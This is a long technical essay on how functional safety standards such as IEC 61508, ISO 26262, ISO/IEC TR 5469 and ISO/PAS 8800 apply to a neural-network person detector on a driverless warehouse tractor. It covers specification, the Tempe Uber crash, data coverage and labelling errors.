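The tractor's developers must know which standard governs the vehicle before they can decide how thoroughly to develop its network. Developers apply IEC 61508 directly where their product or industry has no standard of its own, according to IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition. The tractor does have one, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) uses this standard to classify a warehouse vehicle much like the tractor in a worked example. The document is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions.

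According to TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. Developers who have found the product standard therefore still have to work out how far the software methods in IEC 61508 suit a network.

The SIL stays the same whatever technology they choose. Braband and Schäbe point out that hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, because analysts ask what happens if it fails, not what is inside. The tractor would still need SIL 2 if it used a laser scanner instead of a neural network to look for people, though the methods for reaching SIL 2 would differ.

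### How a level selects methods

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, and its Annex A contains tables of techniques, most of which each cover one phase of development. Each row names a technique and grades it for each level as highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), neither recommended nor discouraged, or not recommended (NR). Developers may omit a highly recommended technique or use one marked NR, but they have to record their reasons and agree them with the assessor. The 2010 edition arranges the grades by SIL. The draft third edition arranges them by the required systematic capability, which is SC 2 for the tractor.

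ISO 26262 works similarly in its Part 6, on software, but has its own levels, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, the most demanding. A double plus means highly recommended, a plus means recommended, and a circle means no recommendation for or against. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reproduces the 2011 edition's table of mechanisms for handling errors in the software architecture:

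| Mechanism | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Suppose the tractor also crosses a public road between two halls, and its developers apply ISO 26262 and arrive at ASIL C. Graceful degradation (falling back to reduced but safe operation) is then highly recommended. The developers need either to use it or to give a good reason for leaving it out, whereas at ASIL B they could have relied on one of the other mechanisms with little explanation.

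The developers next have to decide what the technique means for a network. IEC lists graceful degradation in its architecture table, and TR 5469 interprets it for AI as a response to lowered certainty in an output. So they write a requirement that the tractor slow to walking pace whenever the network's certainty falls below a threshold. They put the rule in the conventional program, test it with dim and blurred images, and file the results so that an assessor can accept the row.

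The kneeling mechanic may still be in danger, because the tractor keeps its speed if the network reports an empty aisle with high certainty. Under the higher grade, the developers have worked harder on errors that come with a warning, but they have not had to address errors the network makes with high certainty. At ASIL D they would also need redundancy, but an assessor who did not ask what "independent" meant might accept two computers running the same network.

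Although the calculation excludes systematic failures, under the IEC draft developers may claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure measure if they have met all the requirements. For the tractor, developers who had completed the tables would then be able to claim fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Decades of experience with conventional software support that inference, but they offer little support for it when a network meets the same requirements in the tables.

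### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

In the 2010 architecture table, IEC grades both "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and the next entry, dynamic reconfiguration, NR at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4. A developer who scans the table for a SIL 2 tractor could easily conclude that the standard rules out the network.

Braband and Schäbe argue that it does not. They cite the description of the technique in Part 7, which covers AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, or supports maintenance and supervision. On this reading, the row discourages a program that repairs the control system, or works around its faults, while the system is running. Such a program could change a system that engineers had already verified, with unpredictable results. The tractor's network is there to find people, which Braband and Schäbe would call a feature of the system, and it does not correct faults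 in the control system. The Part 7 text also mentions rules derived "directly from the specifications", which sounds much more like a rule-based expert system than a network trained on photographs.

The narrow reading of the row is open to objection because, if unpredictability is the reason for the grade, it seems to count at least as strongly against a network that decides whether to brake. It would be odd to discourage the use of AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and then accept it as the only means of detecting a person. Braband and Schäbe answer that a network can be predictable in a statistical sense, but that answer depends on their failure budget. An assessor who rejects the budget is unlikely to accept the narrow reading.

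On the wording alone, Braband and Schäbe have the better case. The neighbouring row, on dynamic reconfiguration, does not apply to the tractor either, because its network's weights stay fixed. TR 5469 gives a robot that adjusts its own weights as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, and distinguishes this from regular updates under a managed process. But winning this argument helps the developers less than they might hope, because NR was never a ban and the network still has to satisfy the rest of the tables, many of which assume a complete specification and code that a person can read. According to TR 5469, IEC is reviewing the AI row for future editions.

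### How many of the methods carry over

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed the standard's software methods one by one. Part 6 of the 2011 edition specified 75 techniques, 34 for individual software units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside a unit and would write the architecture as ordinary code. They recommended that ISO not encourage using a single network to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because such a system has no stable units to specify or assess. Retraining it on slightly different data can arbitrarily rearrange its internal structure.

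One analysis sorts the 34 unit-level techniques into those that apply directly, those that need adapting and those that do not apply. About 40 per cent, or roughly 14 techniques, do not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read the weights. Techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, apply directly. Fault injection also applies directly, since testers can break connections or alter weights.

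Most of the highly recommended techniques that applied directly belonged to the lower ASILs, so a developer working to ASIL D lost more of the required methods than the overall count suggests. The researchers proposed that ISO state the intent of each technique instead of its details. For instance, the rule about variable names is meant to make programs clear to readers, so ISO could require any accepted technique that increases clarity.

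Even for the 2011 edition, the figures are limited because they give every technique the same weight, and a technique may apply to a network without finding many faults. For example, testers can check a network at the limits of image brightness, but there is no obvious boundary to test between a kneeling person and a pile of sacks. ISO has since revised the standard, and ISO/PAS 8800 now contains an analysis of the gaps between ISO 26262 and machine learning. Anyone developing a road vehicle today should start with ISO/PAS 8800 and treat the 2017 count as an early measurement of the problem.

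For IEC 61508, the closest equivalent is an annex of TR 5469, which goes through the tables of Part 3 row by row. The result looks far more encouraging, because most rows describe the technique as applicable to AI as well. The difference is largely one of scope. Salay and colleagues asked about the trained model, whereas the annex concerns elements of an AI system that already comply with existing standards, such as the libraries that do the arithmetic. This choice of scope partly determines the favourable result. The annex is more cautious about the model itself, describing coding standards as "very difficult" for models and formal verification of a whole AI system as hardly possible.

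Two rows show why developers cannot simply count favourable remarks. The first requires tests that execute every statement and branch of the code. A network's program mostly repeats the same few arithmetic operations millions of times, so a single image may execute nearly all of it. The tractor's developers could truthfully report almost complete coverage without ever showing the network a kneeling person. TR 5469 acknowledges that this measure is less expressive for networks than for traditional code and that covering the range of inputs is hard. The other row recommends stateless software, which keeps no memory between inputs. TR 5469 calls it "not appropriate" for AI, yet a network with fixed weights that examines one image at a time seems clearly stateless. Developers have to ask what each row is meant to achieve, much as Salay and colleagues proposed.

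### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to decide which requirements apply. Developers answer two questions, one about what the AI does in the system and one about how well existing methods fit it. The answer to the first is a usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tractor (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The network that detects people |
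| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that reports a dirty lens to a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
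| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A stock counter on a separate computer |

The route planner is at level C because it changes how often people step in front of the tractor, and therefore how often there is a demand on the safety function. Level D depends on good separation. If the stock counter shared a processor with the person detector and could slow the detector down, the developers could no longer put the counter at level D.

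The answer to the second question determines an element's technology class. An element is in class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in class III if they cannot identify such requirements and methods. One system can contain elements of different classes. For example, the C++ libraries beneath a neural network may be class I while the trained model is class II or III.

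For class I, developers apply the existing standards. For class II at levels A1 to C, they assemble an appropriate set of additional requirements. For class III at those levels, according to TR 5469, there are no known adequate methods. At level D the existing standards suffice whatever the class, because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

The warehouse example in TR 5469 is rated A1 and class II. Its vehicle stops when something enters a protected area. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the scene, and conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view and checks for a violation. The example then names six properties that the network must have:

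- specifiability, or whether developers can state what the network must do and what images it needs
- resistance to domain shift, which is a difference between the training environment and the real one
- verifiability
- robustness to disturbed inputs
- interpretability of the results
- transparency about why the developers chose the components they did

It analyses only verifiability in detail. Developers must define a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, and map their measurements to existing standards for safety sensors. They must also check the verification process itself and set a stopping rule in advance. The evidence includes test plans, statistical analysis and performance indicators for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets.

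The tractor's network has a harder task than a network that estimates distance, which is a reason not to copy the rating. The distance network only has to detect that something solid is two metres away, and a surveyor can measure the right answer. The tractor's network has to recognise that the thing is a person. A closer comparison is TR 5469's automotive example, a camera network whose developers have to decide how to specify a pedestrian's appearance. That network is also rated class II, but laser and radar sensors outside the scope of the example may contribute to the car's result, whereas the tractor has only its camera.

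The rating is weaker evidence than it may appear. Neither example sets a numerical threshold, so class II means that the developers know which methods to use but does not show whether the network has passed. The definition also refers to the necessary risk reduction, which grows with the SIL. Under a strict reading, the same person detector could be class II in a SIL 1 function and class III in a SIL 3 function, if testers could gather enough evidence for the first but not the second. Developers should therefore record the SIL beside the class.

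### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has included these classes in the third edition as "software technology classes". In February 2025 it circulated drafts of Parts 1 and 3 for national committees to vote on. The draft scope of Part 1 covers class I, and also class II "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440", a technical specification that ISO and IEC are writing together. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The tractor's computer could therefore have a SIL 2 hardware calculation whatever the class of its network, but the network itself would need TS 22440.

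The draft of Part 3 instead states that the document applies to class I and then, after a semicolon, only names classes II and III. Read literally, this would apply the software requirements to all three classes unconditionally, even though class III is software for which nobody knows adequate methods. An editing mistake is more likely, perhaps a missing "does not apply". The two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the class definitions, which suggests that the drafters had not yet aligned them. In any case, Part 3 is meant to be used only with Parts 1 and 2, so a developer could hardly avoid the condition in Part 1 by citing Part 3.

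Final drafts have followed. IEC registered Part 2, on hardware, for formal approval on 29 May 2026, and lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting for Parts 1 and 3. IEC's summary of changes to Part 1 includes a clarification of the scope on AI. The ten changes it lists for Part 3 include no such clarification, so developers should compare the two scopes when the edition appears. The Part 3 changes do include separate guidance on "data driven systems", which a reader could mistake for machine learning. In the 2010 edition, the phrase meant general-purpose software that engineers adapt to a site by entering data, such as a track layout for a railway signalling program.

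The 61508 Association, an industry body that nominates members to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the next edition of IEC 61508 on its *Standards Development* page. Until then the 2010 edition applies, including its table row on AI.

TS 22440 may take longer. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice on Part 1, describes requirements for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Developers are to use them alongside the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a British notice on Part 2, describes guidance with specific details on machine learning and a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists.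 Work on Part 1 began by May 2024, when it entered the programme as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period.

If the third edition comes out before TS 22440, its scope will make class II depend on requirements that have not been published. The tractor's developers are in much the same position today. They can apply the 2010 edition to the relay, the conventional program and the libraries, and use TR 5469 to plan the work on the network. But TR 5469 is a technical report with no requirements, so no assessor can certify that a network conforms to it. The assessor has to judge instead whether the developers chose suitable methods and applied them well enough.

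### Lifecycles for machine learning

TR 5469 advises developers to keep the established safety lifecycle and adapt it. That lifecycle usually follows a V-model, which goes down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests that each correspond to an earlier step. Training a network involves many rounds of adjusting data and retraining. TR 5469 accepts an incremental version of the V, in which developers revalidate the network as it changes, and maps the stages of an AI lifecycle standard, ISO/IEC 5338, to those of IEC 61508.

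ISO/PAS 8800 gives road vehicle developers a fuller structure. They analyse hazards for the whole vehicle outside the document and bring the results in as safety requirements. The clauses then cover safety management, the assurance argument, requirements for the AI system, the choice of technology and architecture, data, testing, safety analysis, operation and tools. Datasets have their own lifecycle, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. A team following the document would treat the tractor's training images much like a component, and would have to check them against a written requirement before training began.

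The document differs most from the graded tables in how it determines the amount of work required. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements. The document instead focuses on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, in which developers explain why their evidence is sufficient. This avoids meaningless results, such as complete code coverage from a single image, but it also removes the minimum set by a table, which a hurried team has to meet or explain why it did not. A persuasive argument can hide weak evidence, and assessors need more knowledge of machine learning to judge one than to check a table.

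ISO/PAS 8800 does not directly use TR 5469's classes and usage levels, but it relates its scope to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Where ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for an AI technology, ISO equates the case with TR 5469's class I.

The European research project SAFEXPLAIN stays closer to existing practice. Its *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that developers apply together with conventional functional safety management, the procedures a company uses to plan and control safety work. It starts from the V-model and adds the phases that AI requires. Javier Fernández and Irune Yarza of the Spanish research centre IKERLAN, who helped develop AI-FSM, presented it in a webinar. The announcement, HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems*, describes AI development as crashing "head-on" into traditional safety processes.

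An annex of this kind suits a company that already has certified procedures, because its engineers can keep using them for the rest of the tractor. But AI-FSM is a project's proposal and has not been through a standards committee, so developers cannot formally claim conformity by following it. Its licence also excludes commercial use, so a manufacturer would need permission to copy the text into its own procedures.

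Aviation regulators already judge conventional software by how rigorously developers worked, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends that approach to trained models under the name learning assurance. EASA's guidance presents the lifecycle as a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers move from requirements through data preparation to training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there. The second V would matter for the tractor too, because the network that runs on a small on-board computer may differ numerically from the one the developers trained. Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on a joint process standard for such systems, ARP6983/ED-324.

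All of these lifecycles keep the early analysis and the final validation of the whole system, and add work on data and training between them. The tractor's developers could combine parts of several lifecycles, provided they agree the combination with their assessor during safety planning. An assessor who first sees the combination after training may ask for evidence that the developers can no longer produce, such as a record of why they rejected certain images.

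### Self-evolving safety components in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that sells the tractor in the European Union must also comply with Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that they comply.

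On a plain reading, a network whose weights stay fixed after release does not evolve, so the tractor would fall outside this category. The word "partially" leaves some doubt, especially if the manufacturer collects images from customers' warehouses and sends out a retrained network every few months. The manufacturer would do well to settle the question with an assessment body before choosing a development process. A tractor whose network continued to learn in the warehouse would clearly fall into the category. TR 5469 would not help its developers, since it restricts learning to the development stage at every usage level except D.

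## Avoiding faults in the specification and the data

Nobody can write rules that pick out every person in a photograph. A developer might define a person as an upright shape between 1.4 and 2.1 metres tall with a head above two shoulders. A kneeling mechanic would not fit this definition, and a rule loose enough to include him would probably also include a pile of sacks. Developers use a neural network because such rules fail, but they still have to define a person, and they do so largely with examples.

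*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* calls this a paradox, because machine learning is most useful where nobody can give an exact specification, but the result is hard to verify without one. The paper takes the training data to represent the specification. It is by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. Their system resembles the tractor's, using cameras and a network to stop a robot arm when someone comes near.

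The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, adds that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers have to assume that an image between two training images should get an answer between their labels. If nobody in the training images kneels, developers have little reason to assume this for the kneeling mechanic. This gap in the data is then a design fault, like the omission in the water alarm's specification.

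A gap in the data is also harder to spot than one in a written specification. A reviewer may notice that a specification never mentions kneeling, but is unlikely to notice that 100,000 images never show it. Inspecting the finished network does not help either. O'Brien (2025) points out in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* that engineers cannot trace a requirement to the place in a network that implements it. Developers therefore write down as much as they can before training and derive each document from the one before, starting with the hazards and ending with the data.

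### Starting from the hazards

IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, advises against writing the specification around images the team already owns, which is tempting because images are expensive. Suppose the tractor's manufacturer has 200,000 images from its forklift trucks, all taken on the day shift. The team writes that the network shall detect "warehouse staff in high-visibility vests", which the images support well. The safety function then no longer covers night cleaners and visiting lorry drivers, although nobody decided to exclude them.

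A team can avoid fitting the specification to the available data by finishing the hazard analysis before looking at existing images. The analysts ask who could be in the tractor's path and how they might get there, and the team uses the answers to decide which images to collect. If the limits of a specification match those of an existing data set, the team probably looked at the data first.

Starting from the hazards does not guarantee a complete specification. IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which seems unambiguous but does not cover a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through.

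Kurzidem and colleagues accept that the first specification will be incomplete and improve it through repeated rounds of data collection, training and evaluation. If they cannot meet a requirement, they renegotiate it based on how the system will be used. That is reasonable if the developers slow the tractor down or fence off an aisle, because the hazard changes too. But if they replace "any person" with "any standing person" because the network cannot detect people who are not standing, the mechanic is in as much danger as before, and the specification no longer shows that danger.

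### Stating the operating domain

The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the tractor is meant to work. The list of root causes of AI risk in *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) begins with an inadequate specification of this domain. The paper classes this as a procedural problem, meaning one that arises from people's decisions and is hard to detect with metrics. It also assigns the problem to the whole application, not just the AI system, so domain experts have to help. For the tractor, a night supervisor may know things about the aisles that a data scientist would not think to ask about.

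Kurzidem and colleagues describe their domain in short entries, each with a limit and an assumption. One entry puts human walking speed at 1,600 millimetres a second and applies to all personnel whom the safety function protects. The tractor's developers can turn this entry into a distance. Suppose the tractor travels at 2 metres a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared (invented figures). It stops in

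2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 metres

and takes 2.5 seconds to do so. In that time a walking person covers 4 metres. The network must therefore detect someone who is walking towards the tractor at a distance of 7 metres, and must look about 4 metres to either side of the path.

The calculation holds only if people walk. Someone who runs at 4 metres a second covers 10 metres while the tractor stops. The developers can design for runners, or state that staff must not run and check whether they obey. If trial recordings show people moving faster than the limit, the entry is wrong, however well the network performs.

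IET also distinguishes between inputs from normal operation, inputs that arise when something else fails, and inputs created by an attacker. A clean image of a dim aisle belongs to the first group, an image taken through a cracked lens to the second, and an image with a misleading sticker in view to the third. Developers who list only normal conditions will have no requirement for the cracked lens, but the network will still produce an output for that image.

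### Turning the safety function into requirements on the network

From the top-level requirement that a forceful collision with a person be improbable, Kurzidem and colleagues derive a requirement that the network have a "sufficiently low" rate of missed people within the operating domain. The tractor's developers need a number for this. At SIL 2 in continuous use, the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. Suppose one person an hour steps into the path, and the developers give the whole limit to the network, leaving nothing for the camera, the computer or the brakes. The network may then miss at most

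10⁻⁶ failures an hour ÷ 1 encounter an hour = 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter

or one encounter in a million. Busier aisles make the target stricter, which is why the earlier example with ten demands an hour gave one in ten million. If the hardware uses half the limit, the target at one encounter an hour becomes one in two million. All of this holds only if a SIL figure may be applied to a network at all, which engineers dispute.

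A target of this kind is easy to state in the wrong unit. Kurzidem and colleagues tested their detection network on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about 25 per cent. They had deliberately included hard cases, so this is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. They took their limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour from a machinery standard. They reasoned that if a person appears in n successive images, the network misses them in all n with probability 0.2518ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻⁵ when n is 9. This compares a probability per sequence of images with a limit per hour.

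But 0.2518⁹ is a probability per encounter and the limit is a rate per hour, so comparing them requires the number of encounters per hour. At one encounter an hour, nine images give about 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, which meets the limit. At ten encounters an hour, they give about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is four times the limit, and the system would need eleven images.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which Kurzidem and colleagues equate with having no systematic errors. They then show two systematic errors, missing a person who is bending to tie a shoe and missing a person largely hidden by a carried box. Repetition gives little protection against such errors, as with the 12 images in Pai's aircraft system.

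For the tractor, a better requirement would count encounters instead of images and state how many misses the developers allow per encounter. It would give the assumed number of encounters per hour alongside the target. It would also specify how accurately the network must locate the person, because the conventional program needs that position to determine whether they are in the path. If an assessor finds a score per image and a limit per hour with nothing to connect them, the specification has a fault.

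### The accident in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then alternately as an unknown object and a vehicle, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

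The system used an object's classification to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions, so each change erased the record of the woman's steady walk across the road. The system did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

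By then the car could not avoid her within Uber's braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, ignoring processing delay, the car could have stopped from that speed in a little over 40 metres. It was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have left enough room to stop.

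The NTSB concluded that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had restricted testing by speed, type of road and weather, and all three restrictions allowed the car to be on that road that night. People walked there, and the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, along with signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The system's requirements therefore left out people crossing where they should not, even though the operating domain included them.

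The system could predict that a person would cross the road, even away from a crosswalk, if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. With a steadier classifier, the gap in the specification might therefore have gone unnoticed for longer. The crash also had other causes. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB criticised Uber for removing the second operator, rarely monitoring the remaining one and having an inadequate safety culture. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

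The tractor's developers could make the same mistake outside the network. If the conventional program assumes that people stay on marked walkways, the tractor may not stop even if the network detects the mechanic perfectly. The developers can guard against this by listing what the program assumes about each kind of object and asking the warehouse staff who breaks those assumptions. An object whose classification keeps changing as it moves through a recording is an early warning of this problem.

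### Requirements on the data

For each scenario, the National Academies want designers to specify how much training data they need and what properties it must have. O'Brien likewise recommends identifying the factors that affect the model's behaviour, then checking that both the training and the test set cover their full range. Kurzidem and colleagues provide three of these factors for a person detector, because the safety-critical misses they found involved hidden bodies, unusual poses or unexpected clothing such as a fire protection suit. Adding lighting gives a coverage table for the tractor (the values are invented):

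| Factor | Values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | standing, walking, bending, kneeling, sitting, lying | 6 |
| Clothing | everyday clothes, dark overalls, high-visibility vest, hooded winter coat, full protective suit | 30 |
| Lighting | bright, dim, deep shadow, glare from an open door | 120 |
| Occlusion | fully visible, legs hidden, upper body hidden, only head or one limb visible | 480 |

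Four short rows produce 480 cells. Adding three distances and four directions the person might face raises the number to 5,760. At 100 encounters per cell, the developers would need 48,000 encounters for the smaller table and 576,000 for the larger one.

They could require only that every pair of values appear together, rather than every combination. The small table contains 134 pairs, and a single encounter covers six of them, so a few dozen well-chosen encounters could include every pair once. But the network may miss the mechanic only when he is kneeling, in dark overalls and in a dim aisle, and a data set could contain each pair of those conditions without containing all three together.

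If one encounter in 100,000 falls into a cell that the network always misses, that cell alone exceeds the one-in-a-million target tenfold. Developers can rule out combinations that cannot occur, but each exclusion needs a reason that a reviewer can check. They also have to choose the right factors, because even a full table does not cover a condition that has no row, such as people carrying mirrors.

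Adding more data does not make up for poor coverage. The National Academies describe how designers plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much they need. Suppose the tractor's network misses 1 per cent of encounters after training on 10,000 images, and its miss rate halves each time the developers quadruple the data. To reach one miss in a million encounters, the miss rate must fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes 10⁸ times as much data, or a trillion images. Training also tends to trade more errors in rare situations for fewer in common ones, so much of the improvement could be in detecting people standing in good light. The requirement should therefore set a number for each cell or scenario.

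The coverage table belongs to the data lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. According to O'Brien, the standard requires developers to set requirements for the data set, identify its insufficiencies, analyse its safety and verify it, but can leave them unsure how to meet those requirements. For the tractor, the team would produce the coverage table in the requirements phase. It would choose the warehouses, cameras and labelling instructions in the design phase, then record and label the images in the implementation phase. During verification, the team would count the encounters in each cell. During validation, it would check whether the table describes real warehouses, for instance by comparing it with a week of ordinary recordings. Maintenance would cover later corrections and additions.

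To count cells, somebody has to tag each image with the pose, clothing and other values it shows. O'Brien distinguishes an image's pixels from its meaning, and two images with very different pixels may both show a man standing in a vest. An automatic check can therefore find a wide range of brightness and colour even if no image shows a person kneeling.

### Collecting the images

IET names four factors that developers should consider to keep systematic errors out of the data: independence, reliability, bias and drift. Independence is about keeping training and test data separate. Drift, a change in the inputs over time, mainly matters after release. Problems with reliability and bias can arise while the team is recording data.

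IET uses "reliability" to mean that the data reaching the model must be trustworthy enough for the level of risk, so the sensors need the same care as in any other safety system. The team should also record training images with the production camera in its production position. If the developers collect images with phones at eye height, but the tractor's camera sits 60 centimetres above the floor, the network learns from views it will never receive. If the network performs well on the archived images but badly on the first images from a real tractor, the recording equipment is one of the first things to check.

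Bias can enter the data through a coincidence. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of data sets in which all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from night. The National Academies mention a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. If the tractor's team stages its scenes with people on Saturdays, when the racks are empty, and records the vacant aisles on weekdays, when the racks are full, a network could learn to associate empty racks with people. To prevent this, the team can record each aisle with and without people in the same session. It can also alter the backgrounds of some images and check that the detections stay the same.

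Sampling causes a different difficulty because training and measurement need different proportions. For training, the team wants far more kneeling people than a warehouse normally contains. For an estimate of the miss rate in service, it needs the proportions found in service. Suppose the network misses one in 10,000 upright people and one in ten kneeling people (again invented). A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of about 5 per cent. In a warehouse where one encounter in 500 is with a kneeling person, the rate is

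0.998 × 0.0001 + 0.002 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0003

or three in 10,000. O'Brien weights failure rates by context in the same way as Pai's formula weights single inputs. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 150 for the same network, so a report that gives only one of them, without the proportions, is of little use to an assessor.

Some cells represent situations that are too dangerous or too rare to record, such as a person lying in front of a moving tractor. IET suggests simulation, which also removes the need for manual labels because the person's position is already stored in the program. But simulated images are only as representative as the model that generates them. Images of a simulated mechanic whose overalls never crease would fill a cell in the table but do little to help the network detect real mechanics. The developers should mark simulated images as such and count them separately.

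### Labelling the images

When an annotator fails to label a person, it does more harm than losing one example, because the person counts as background during training. If the network then misses an unlabelled person during testing, the miss is scored as correct.

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues drew attention to label errors by estimating that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels, on average, were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks. Later work has looked at object detection, where annotators draw a box around each object and can therefore overlook one altogether. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known image collections and compared the results with the original labels. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday ones. The percentages are relative to the number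 of original labels:

| Data set | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, clear and larger objects | Badly placed boxes, clear and larger objects | Wrong class, clear and larger objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| KITTI | 57.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |

KITTI's figure of 57.4 per cent is easy to misuse, since it includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers marked "don't care" because they contained unlabelled objects. The stricter columns count only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators agreed on with a probability of at least 0.8, and there KITTI's share of missing boxes is 2.4 per cent.

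The stricter count may leave out people the tractor has to detect. If its camera has a focal length of 800 pixels, an object's height in the image, in pixels, is 800 times its real height divided by its distance. Someone walking behind stacked pallets with only the top 30 centimetres visible is about 34 pixels tall at 7 metres, the distance at which the network has to detect them. The developers should derive the smallest size to label from the stopping distance and put it in the labelling instructions.

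Nobody labelled these research collections under a safety process, so the percentages may not carry over to a warehouse data set. The pattern is more likely to carry over, because small or half-hidden objects are easy to overlook in any collection. Even after relabelling, three expert reviewers found that the labels lacked 11.6 per cent of the visible objects in KITTI and 3.8 per cent in Cityscapes. The new labels changed the detectors' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks but useless for checking whether one meets a target of one in a million.

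Ambiguous instructions, such as the one that led annotators to leave out people sitting on trolleys, also cause errors. KITTI has a separate class for seated persons, which a team must remember to include in training. In an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) found that at least 18 per cent of the labels were missing or inaccurate. They replaced the question "What is a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones, about whether the object is a real human and what the person is doing. Eleven annotators answered each question. The researchers multiplied the share who saw a human by the share who saw someone standing or walking, and used the product as the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

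Splitting the question reduced disagreement, but the tractor's developers should use only the first question, whether a human is present, to decide the label. The hazard analysis calls for the tractor to stop whatever the person is doing. If the label also depended on the second question, whether the person is standing or walking, a kneeling mechanic would score close to zero and be left out of the data, even if all eleven annotators recognised a human. Answers to the second question can supply the pose for the coverage table.

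The developers must also decide how to handle disagreement between annotators. The 2026 relabelling kept objects with a probability above 0.5. If four out of eleven annotators see a person in a dark corner, that rule discards the object, whereas a cautious driver would stop. For a safety function, it makes more sense to keep such cases and set the threshold according to how much harm a missed object could cause.

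In the 2025 study, finding and drawing the boxes by two methods took about 104 seconds of work per box, and validating them took about another 125 seconds. At that rate, labelling one person in each of the 48,000 encounters in the coverage table would take roughly 3,000 hours. Teams can save some of this time by letting an existing network propose the labels, but annotators tend to accept a proposal when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues measured this effect in 2026 by asking annotators about some objects with and without a proposed class. It was evident in Pascal VOC and weak or absent in KITTI, so the tractor's team would have to run the same comparison on its own images.

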